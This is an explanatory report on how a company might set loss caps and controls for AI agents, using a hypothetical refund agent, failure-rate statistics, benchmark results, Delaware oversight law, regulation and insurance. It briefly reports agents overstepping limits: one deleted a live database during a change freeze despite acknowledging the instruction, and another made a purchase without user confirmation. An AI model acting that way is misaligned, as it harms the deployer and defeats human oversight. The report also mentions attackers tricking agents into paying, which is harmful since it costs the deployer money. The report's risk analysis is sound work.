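Using models from several developers helps, but probably less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

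Some of this similarity may arise only because certain questions are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on what researchers assume independent models would do, and on which models and questions they include. Whatever the cause, if two models misread the same kind of forged receipt, a forger can cheat both of the retailer's agents. Using a second developer protects the retailer better against a bad update than against shared errors, since one company's update does not change the other's model.

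### Actions that nobody can undo

A spending cap works because the harm is spread over many small payments, so the cap can stop the agent after 120 of them instead of 1,333. The cap does not help when a single action causes the whole loss, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending customers' records to a stranger. Discovering the action quickly doesn't help much either if nobody can reverse it.

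Nagaraj and Lee state this as a theorem. Suppose an irreversible event costs at least 50,000 dollars and has a 0.59 percent chance of happening in a session. It then accounts for more than half of the worst 1 percent of sessions, so the average loss in those sessions is at least about 30,000 dollars, compared with their money budget of 2,500 dollars. More monitoring and better recovery procedures cannot bring this loss within the budget because they don't change the event's probability or cost. The company has to prevent the action, for example by withholding the necessary permission or by sending such requests through a separate system with its own authorization.

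The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption that human review cannot stop the irreversible action before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if review can sometimes intervene. If reviewers stop 90 percent of such actions, the minimum falls to about 3,000 dollars, which is still over budget. If they stop 95 percent, the formula no longer rules the agent out. The retailer therefore needs to know which of its controls act before the money leaves. Besides having clerks approve payments, it could hold large refunds for a day so that staff have time to cancel a mistake.

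Approval before payment costs staff time, so the retailer should use it only where it saves more than it costs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for controls on agents. Suppose a check costs 50 cents and a clerk catches 80 percent of wrong refunds. With an error rate of 0.5 percent, each check saves on average 0.4 percent of the refund's value, so it pays for itself on refunds above 125 dollars. In a test on 1,000 records of real coding agents, Xu and colleagues found that using this rule to decide when to intervene reduced expected shortfall at the 95 percent level by 72 percent. They calculated the losses from their own rules because insurers do not yet have a history of claims that would provide real losses.

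Irreversible actions may be only a small part of what most agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its public service, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. About half of the actions were in software engineering, where developers can undo many changes. The refund agent is riskier in this respect, because every successful claim ends in a payment. The percentage also counts an email to one customer the same as the loss of a database.

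Telling an agent not to do something does not prevent the agent from doing it. *Bounded Loops* cites an incident from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave the live system alone, but nothing in the software enforced it.

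## How well can an agent's failure rate be known?

The highest daily cap that satisfied the retailer's board depended on a guess that the refund agent has a serious fault once every two years. The retailer could test this guess by running the agent and counting its failures, a method that works well for ordinary mistakes but less well for serious ones. Even the best possible result, no serious faults, would be only weak evidence that they are rare.

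### What a clean record proves

Say each refund has the same small probability p of going badly wrong, independently of the others. The chance that n refunds in a row all go well is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, the retailer looks for the p that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

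p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that fewer than 1 refund in 100,000 goes badly wrong, the retailer needs 300,000 refunds without such a failure, or 15 months of the agent's work. The developer may replace the model in that time, and the count then starts again. If one of those refunds goes badly wrong, the retailer needs about 474,000 refunds in total.

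The same rule applies to time, so showing that a fault occurs less than once in two years takes six years without one. After one year without a fault, the retailer cannot rule out three faults a year from the record alone. At three faults a year, the highest cap within the board's tolerances would fall from 71,000 dollars a day to about 18,000, less than half of what the agent pays out on a normal day. The retailer can justify its 60,000-dollar cap only if it has other reasons to think faults are rare.

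Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have known about this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some period without failure should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. After a year without failure, the chance of five more is one in six. An observer can be much more confident than this only if they had good reason to think the program was reliable before the test began.

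A vendor's track record is weak evidence that its next product will be reliable. If ten out of ten earlier products met the required standard, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance, and only if it resembles the others. Finding and fixing faults also helps less over time, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one. This is a concern with a language model, since a sentence added to its instructions to correct one mistake may change how it handles other claims.

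Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

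A refund agent doesn't have to be as reliable as an aircraft. It may also benefit from an exception Butler and Finelli describe for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. The retailer could replay 300,000 old claims in far less than 15 months. But somebody has to decide whether each answer was right, which at a minute per claim would take 5,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work for a clerk. The exception is most useful for failures that software can recognize, such as a payment above the price of the goods.

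### Where the assumptions fail

The arithmetic above treats every refund as a separate trial, but some faults hit all refunds together. The two-day fault in the retailer's loss estimate came from a bad model update, so the relevant trial is an update, and good refunds between updates add almost no evidence about whether the next update will be bad. If the agent has been through five updates and 300,000 refunds without trouble, the retailer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a bad update is below 45 percent.

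The mix of claims also changes, for example after Christmas. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict failures in another. Butler and Finelli add that measuring a failure rate takes even more testing when it varies over time, because testers have to estimate it separately for each period.

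Attackers make a measured failure rate even less reliable, because they look for the cases that fail. If one in 10,000 possible messages would trick the agent into paying, a criminal who generates 10,000 varied messages has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works. After finding one, the criminal can make the agent fail as often as they want, up to the cap.

Finally, the retailer can count only the failures it notices. If its checks catch a third of data leaks, a record with no known leaks in 300,000 claims supports an upper limit of 3 leaks per 100,000 claims instead of 1. Some failures are also much less likely to be reported than others. A customer will probably complain if the agent refuses a valid claim, but probably won't if it pays 60 dollars too much.

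### How consistent are current agents?

Most published tests of agents measure capability, meaning how often an agent completes a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured several other qualities that matter to a deployer. It tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a simulated airline service desk called τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 general office-style tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench is fairly close to the retailer's case because its agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations.

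Each model tried each task five times under the same conditions. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. All the models scored low, even though the researchers set randomness to zero wherever possible. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of solving a problem.

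How consistently an agent fails affects what a retailer can do about its errors. Suppose an agent handles 90 percent of claims correctly. If it always fails on the same tenth of claims, testers can identify the pattern and the retailer can send those claims to a clerk. If it instead has a 10 percent chance of failing on any claim, there is no pattern to find, and five attempts at the same claim will all succeed only 59 percent of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, therefore recommends measuring how often all repeated trials succeed, leave the right records and cause no side effects. It also recommends measuring everything an agent does to reach its result. An agent that opens a stranger's account before paying the correct refund has not done the job properly.

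Rabanser and colleagues also disrupted the tasks and found that most models coped well when a tool failed or the data changed format, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. A retailer would normally expect the opposite, and few engineers would think to test whether "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" get the same response.

Recent models are better calibrated than older ones, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. When they report 80 percent confidence, for example, they are right closer to 80 percent of the time. But calibration alone doesn't help a clerk decide which claims to check. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence on every claim and gets 90 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't use its confidence to tell which claims are more likely to be wrong. To be useful for this, the agent's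 confidence has to be higher on the claims it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. Models have generally improved at this on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

The results on severity are more encouraging. Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and most of the violations were minor or moderate. For every model, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

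Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress brought only small gains in reliability. That is true of their overall score, but a deployer could easily misread the conclusion, because the score leaves out safety violations, where progress was clear, and is meant to separate reliability from accuracy. An agent that always fails the same 20 percent of tasks is perfectly consistent, and so is a successor that always fails the same 5 percent, even though the successor makes a quarter as many mistakes.

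The test is also too small to measure rare failures. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 and ran each five times, for a total of 130 runs. A model with no serious violations in 130 independent runs could still commit one in every 43 runs. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the model could fail even more often than that. A failure that affects one refund in 1,000 would occur 20 times a month at the retailer but would probably not appear in this test. Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to judge violations and did not test deliberate attacks.

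Newer models still perform worse at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities. Results also vary greatly between tasks within one company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own data, agents finished 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. An average over such different tasks would be almost useless to a retailer estimating how often an agent will mishandle refunds.

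### Why a 27-hour time horizon says little about refunds

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, developed by the nonprofit evaluator METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the time a human expert takes to do a task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models did less well on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations that the models designed for it useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

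The "27 hours" figure describes the difficulty of tasks on which the agent fails half the time. It doesn't mean that an executive can leave the agent alone for a day, and no retailer would give an agent access to its bank account at that failure rate. The figure also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. Handing in a program with a bug and deleting the test machine's files each count as one failed task.

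Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. The first published estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, were a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The method fits a smooth curve relating task length to the chance of success. Extending that curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds at 99 percent and two seconds at the refund agent's 99.5 percent.

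Those last two figures are unreliable, because at such high success rates they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Giving an agent shorter tasks in that range may therefore do little to make it more reliable. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace, which is good news for deployers, but they cannot work out the current level from a growth rate alone.

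The published horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they barely affect the doubling time. METR (2026) found in a March note that estimates of the horizon at 80 percent success depend even more on modelling choices.

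Some estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time now come from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours with data from inside two AI developers. Its ratios imply that the developers' agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Naam derived the benchmark figure from a general index of capability. But even a large error would leave a wide gap, and METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

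An agent's failures can also be concentrated in certain tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50 percent success rate overall may therefore always succeed at some tasks. A retailer can find out whether its own claims are among them only by testing the agent on those claims.

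### Incident reports, system cards, pilots and shadow running

Public databases of AI incidents are useful for deciding what to test. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a retailer can check whether its own agent could skip an approval in the same way. But these databases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They depend largely on journalists and volunteers, who hear about spectacular failures at well-known companies but seldom about a retailer overpaying its customers. Like IBM's incident count, they also omit how many times agents did the same job without trouble. If a database contains no refund agents, the retailer can conclude that few companies have reported problems with them, but not that they are safe.

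A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests, can help a deployer compare models and learn about their known weaknesses. If the card reports that a model resists prompt injection less well than its predecessor, the retailer has a good reason to delay an upgrade. But the retailer should not use the card's failure percentage in its own loss estimate. The developer chose which results to publish, and it tested the model with its own tools, instructions and attacks, while the retailer's agent uses a payment system the developer has never seen.

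A pilot solves this problem by using the real agent on real customers, but its small sample is a weakness. If the retailer handles 2,000 claims in a pilot and sees no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent by the rule of three, or 30 serious failures a month at full volume. Pilots also tend to run under favourable conditions, because managers choose a simple product line, staff watch closely, and fraudsters have not yet heard about the agent.

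In shadow running, a stricter version of the suggestion-only stage, clerks decide every claim without seeing what the agent would have done. This yields up to 20,000 trials a month on real claims, and the agent's bad decisions do no harm. For ordinary errors, it is probably the best evidence a deployer can get before launch. But it can't show how a conversation would have gone if the agent had asked the questions. It also doesn't test the payment step, so it would miss an agent that pays twice when the bank's system is slow to respond. Nor does it test the agent against criminals who experiment to find its weaknesses, because they have no reason to do so until the agent can pay claims.

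### What the retailer can and cannot estimate

Frequent mistakes are easy to measure. If clerks recheck 2,000 randomly chosen refunds and find 10 errors, the estimated error rate is 0.5 percent, and the true rate probably lies between 0.24 and 0.92 percent. If the errors are of average size, the retailer probably loses between 2,900 and 11,000 dollars a month. To narrow the error-rate range to about a tenth of a percentage point on either side, the clerks would need to check roughly 19,000 refunds, nearly a month's worth. Few retailers would need that precision for a loss this small.

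| Failure | Best evidence | What the retailer could know after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | Software that matches every payment to an order | Nearly the exact number |
| Payment to someone who was not owed it | Random sample of paid claims | The rate, within a factor of about two |
| Refusal of a valid claim | Random sample of refused claims | The rate, with similar precision |
| Exposure of another customer's data | Search of the agent's logs | At best, a rate below 1 in 80,000 claims if the search finds none |
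| Bad model update | The record of past updates | Almost nothing; five good updates allow a 45 percent chance of a bad one |
| New kind of attack | Tests by hired attackers | Which known attacks work, but not when a new one will appear |

The failures in the upper rows are common, inexpensive and easy to check, so the retailer can observe many of them without losing much money. Those in the lower rows are rare or caused deliberately, and they account for most of the possible loss. More months of smooth operation barely improve the estimates of how often they occur. If a board receives a single "failure rate" for the agent, that figure will mostly reflect the failures in the upper rows.

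The retailer can still measure what happens once a rare fault begins. Its engineers could load a deliberately faulty version of the agent into a copy of the payment system, without telling the staff on duty, and time how long the staff take to stop it. Even if ten drills all end within a day, the chance that the next one takes longer could still be one in four. But the retailer can run ten drills in a few months, while ten real faults would take 20 years at a rate of one every two years.

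## What do law, regulators and insurers require?

Courts and regulators rarely tell a board how much loss from an AI agent is acceptable, even when the board cannot learn how often the agent will fail badly. They mostly ask how the company made its decision and what it monitors afterwards. Insurers and suppliers do write amounts into their contracts, but those amounts limit only what the insurer or supplier will pay, and the deployer can lose more.

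### The Delaware duty of oversight

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law determines when their directors are personally liable for failing to supervise the business. A shareholder usually brings the claim on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), and any damages go to the company.

Directors' modern duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had to pay about $250 million after investigations into whether it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system that gives them timely and accurate information. The system's level of detail is a matter of business judgment, and directors are liable only for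 "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Allen found essentially no evidence of such a failure at Caremark. He thought this demanding test probably benefited shareholders, because it made capable people more willing to serve on boards.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and treated it as part of directors' duty of loyalty. This matters because company charters often excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Such a clause does not protect a director who consciously disregards the need for an oversight system, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' and officers' liability. A shareholder therefore has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors either never tried to set up a reporting system or had one and knowingly failed to monitor it.

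In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder met that test. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. According to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, managers did not have to report on it regularly, and the board had no schedule for discussing it. Managers gave the board some favourable information but not important reports that were much less favourable. The directors replied that Blue Bell followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly told them about operations. The court answered that managers at any company probably discuss operations at every board meeting. Because food safety was "essential and mission critical" to Blue Bell, the board had to make an effort to monitor it. The court let the lawsuit proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

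Shareholders are much less likely to win when they object to the amount of risk a board accepted. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), they argued that directors had ignored signs of trouble in subprime mortgages, on which the bank lost billions. A Delaware judge dismissed the claim. Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk, and its audit and risk committee had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The judge distinguished failing to monitor employees who break the law from failing to recognise the size of a business risk. Companies earn returns by taking risks, and a judge who already knows the outcome cannot reliably tell a bad decision from an unlucky one. He did not rule out that a claim over business risk could succeed on other facts, but he called the burden on shareholders extremely high.

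Under these rulings, a Delaware court is unlikely to hold directors liable if they study the loss estimates and approve a daily limit of 500,000 dollars for the refund agent, even if the limit is unwise. Directors who never ask whether the company's agents have limits have a weaker defense, even if an engineer has set a sensible limit.

### A board with no reports on its agents

How much weaker the case is depends on what the agents do. Mistaken refunds are an ordinary business loss, and the refund agent is probably not mission critical to the retailer. If the agent also handles payment data, a leak could break privacy law, which would bring the case closer to Blue Bell's. The case against a hospital board that received no reports on agents that order medicines would be closer still. The law firm Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) tells directors to monitor AI governance, particularly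 where AI is a mission-critical risk.

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have sued directors over AI elsewhere, but the best-known suits concern the material that companies used to train models. They include suits against the directors of Adobe in April (The D&O Diary, 2026) and Microsoft in June (The D&O Diary, 2026). Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports a similar suit against the board of Google's parent company.

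A recent decision about aircraft gives a better idea of how a court might treat reports on agents. On August 13, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed claims against Boeing's directors and officers over a door plug that blew out of an aircraft in January 2024. Shareholders said the board had ignored "dozens of alleged red flags", according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). But the board had received detailed reports on safety and manufacturing, and on what managers were doing about the problems. The judge agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", according to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (2026). Their law firm represented Boeing and the directors, so they had a reason to emphasise the decision's breadth.

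Some directors may worry that asking for reports on agents will create evidence against them. At Boeing, the reports helped the directors, partly because managers had acted on the problems. If a board did nothing after learning every quarter that its agents were exceeding their limits, the reports might not help its directors.

Oversight claims sometimes survive a motion to dismiss. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes one that did in September 2025. In July 2025, a claim against Meta's directors went to trial, perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a public company, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day.

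In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera (2026) considers companies that use AI to detect misconduct and other problems. He recommends that the board ask for a manager who is clearly responsible for the system, regular reports, periodic reviews of the system's performance and limitations, and a way to escalate anomalies. Directors do not have to understand machine learning, and they may rely on experts if they periodically check that this is still reasonable. Executives owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, so a technology chief who suppresses a warning can also be liable.

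Matera adds that the monitoring system can itself show signs of trouble. If the retailer's monitoring AI keeps flagging 40 suspicious refunds a week while customer complaints triple, it may have stopped working. *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) points out that opaque AI also makes it harder to diagnose what went wrong after an incident and to reassure a court. A record of each step the agent took would help with both.

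Other countries can be stricter. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that Australian directors' duties of care and diligence apply to AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that when employees use agents without approval, directors ought to know about the resulting risk, whether or not they actually know. Australian law protects a business judgment only if it was informed. In Delaware, directors who had a working reporting system but honestly did not know about those agents would have a much better defence.

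### Who answers for what an agent tells a customer

A company's liability to its customers is a separate question, and the best-known case involved a chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that said the opposite, and Air Canada refused the refund.

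In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

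The decision comes from a Canadian small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also rests on negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company with good evidence that it tested its chatbot might have a defence that Air Canada lacked. Sookman (2024) calls the ruling incremental because earlier cases had dealt with companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. American lawyers can also argue from apparent authority, which binds a company when its own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that a representative may act for it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this rule to chatbots that carry a company's brand and have an official customer-service role.

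The case shows a gap in the retailer's daily cap, which limits what the agent pays but not what it promises. If the agent tells 3,000 customers after Christmas that they can return opened goods for a full refund, and each refund is 60 dollars, the retailer could owe 180,000 dollars before the payment system has sent anything. The retailer could fix this by counting promised refunds towards the daily total, or by letting the agent quote only approved wording about returns.

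Newer rulings also place responsibility on the company that uses the system. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the information themselves. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the decision and accept that such liability may make some agents unprofitable. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor that advises businesses on AI, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in August treated agents as tools, not persons, under the main federal law against computer hacking. The vendor concludes that a company is responsible for what its agent does on other people's systems. A ruling on one statute can't establish that much, but it is a sensible assumption for a board setting a limit.

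### Rules that reach the limit itself

Banking rules come closest to requiring a numerical limit on the risk from AI agents. Guidelines issued in 2014 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, require large national banks to have a written risk appetite statement with quantitative limits, approved by the board or its risk committee. The OCC can order a bank that falls short to submit a plan for complying. But the bank chooses the limits and does not have to set one for AI agents. The guidelines originally applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, which would exempt most of the banks now covered.

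US banks also follow federal guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. The agencies revised it in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that scores loan applicants but not an agent that reads the score and sends the money. The bank still has to manage the agent's risk under its general duty to operate safely, but it has less detailed instructions for doing so.

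The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the developer, must reduce the risk from each hazard, and the overall risk, until what remains is judged acceptable. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable". Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider.

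Dhiman explains that the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. He also reports a common criticism that a system's class depends mainly on whether its purpose is on the list, not on the measured likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the high-risk rules would not cover the refund agent, which could lose 667,000 dollars in two days, because retail refunds are not on the list. They would cover a tool that assesses consumers' creditworthiness for small loans.

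Singapore's government published a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organizations to restrict an agent's tools and data before deployment and to decide which actions, such as irreversible ones, a person must approve first. The framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

| Rule | Does it bind? | What it requires of a limit |
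|---|---|---|
| Delaware duty of oversight | Yes, for directors of Delaware companies | A good-faith effort to stay informed; no amount |
| OCC guidelines on risk appetite | Yes, for the banks they cover | Quantitative limits, which the bank chooses |
| US guidance on model risk | No, and it leaves out agents | Nothing for agents |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Acceptable residual risk, without a figure |
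| Singapore's framework for agents | No | Restricted access and points for human approval; no amount |

The Australian guide by Evans and colleagues advises boards to bar agents from making "irreversible or high-value transactions above defined thresholds" on their own, but it too leaves each board to set the thresholds.

A law can give a voluntary framework legal force. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI law let companies base a defence on following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but that the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026. A retailer that had adopted a framework mainly for that protection would have had to reconsider that choice within two years.

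### What insurers cover, and what they exclude

Many business insurance policies were written before companies used agents and do not mention them, so neither the insurer nor the customer knows whether a policy covers an agent's mistakes until someone makes a claim. Insurers call this uncertainty "silent AI", and they have begun to resolve it by excluding AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and officers. Under such an exclusion, directors might have to pay for a claim that they failed to oversee AI themselves, even though their insurance would cover the same claim about food safety.

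The retailer has to check which policy would pay for which loss. General liability insurance covers claims by other people for injury, damaged property and some other harms such as defamation. It isn't meant to repay a company for money it sent to the wrong customer, so an AI exclusion in that policy doesn't affect cover for mistaken refunds. If the retailer has cover for those, it is more likely to be under a crime, cyber or technology policy, and a policy against theft may not pay when the agent makes a mistake.

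Insurers worry that a fault in one popular AI model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from one AI supplier's mistake.

Some insurers do sell cover for AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a specialist firm, began offering a policy backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy pays if performance later falls below the expected level. Such a contract has to specify an acceptable level of performance, which the laws above do not. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has written a standard for agents and ties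 its insurance to audits and repeated testing. Because insurers have so little claims history, they rely on these tests and on evidence of controls such as restricted access, human approval and logs.

An insurance policy can also distort a company's own limit. Suppose the retailer buys a policy that pays up to 500,000 dollars a year for agent failures, after the retailer has borne the first 50,000 dollars of each one. With a two-day fault, the split would be:

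| Refund agent's daily cap | Loss from the fault | Insurer pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $120,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| $200,000 | $400,000 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| None | $667,000 | $500,000 | $167,000 |

The retailer pays the same 50,000 dollars whether the cap is 60,000 or 200,000, so it has less reason to keep the cap low, a problem economists call moral hazard. If such faults happen once every two years on average, the insurer can expect to pay about 35,000 dollars a year with the lower cap and 175,000 with the higher one, before allowing for the policy's yearly maximum. If the insurer knows the cap, it can charge more for the higher one or make the lower one a condition of cover.

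The policy's 500,000-dollar limit also doesn't show how much the retailer can afford to lose. A second uncapped fault in the same year would cost the retailer the full 667,000 dollars, because the insurer would already have paid its yearly maximum. The retailer would also pay for ordinary mistakes, which total about 72,000 dollars a year, because none would reach the 50,000-dollar threshold individually. And the insurer may refuse to pay if the retailer described its controls wrongly. If the retailer states in its application that the agent stops at 60,000 dollars a day, but ten copies each keep a separate count, it could lose its cover when the real limit turns out to be 600,000 dollars.

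### What a deployer can recover from its supplier

Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and they often exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If a retailer pays 4,000 dollars a month for its agent and a bad model update makes the agent fail, it could recover at most 48,000 dollars under such a clause. Even after recovering the full amount, it would lose 72,000 dollars from a two-day fault at the 60,000-dollar daily cap, or 619,000 from an uncapped fault. The retailer would first have to prove that the supplier broke the contract, which is difficult if the contract allows the supplier to change the model and does not guarantee accurate output.

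The cap on what a customer can recover from the supplier depends on the price of the software rather than the amount of money it handles. The refund agent pays out $14.4 million a year, 300 times its annual fee. If the supplier cuts its price, the cap falls too, even though the agent can still do as much damage.

A supplier may separately promise to defend its customers against certain claims, such as claims that its model infringes copyright. Enterprise DNA warns that these promises cover specific situations and may not help when an agent causes other kinds of harm. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit on the supplier's liability for data breaches, but a small retailer usually has to accept the standard terms.

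People outside the contract may be able to sue the supplier. Blycha and colleagues note that in July 2024 a federal court in California let a claim proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* on the theory that a supplier of AI for screening applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, let injured consumers claim compensation from software makers. The retailer could not recover its mistaken refunds by either route.

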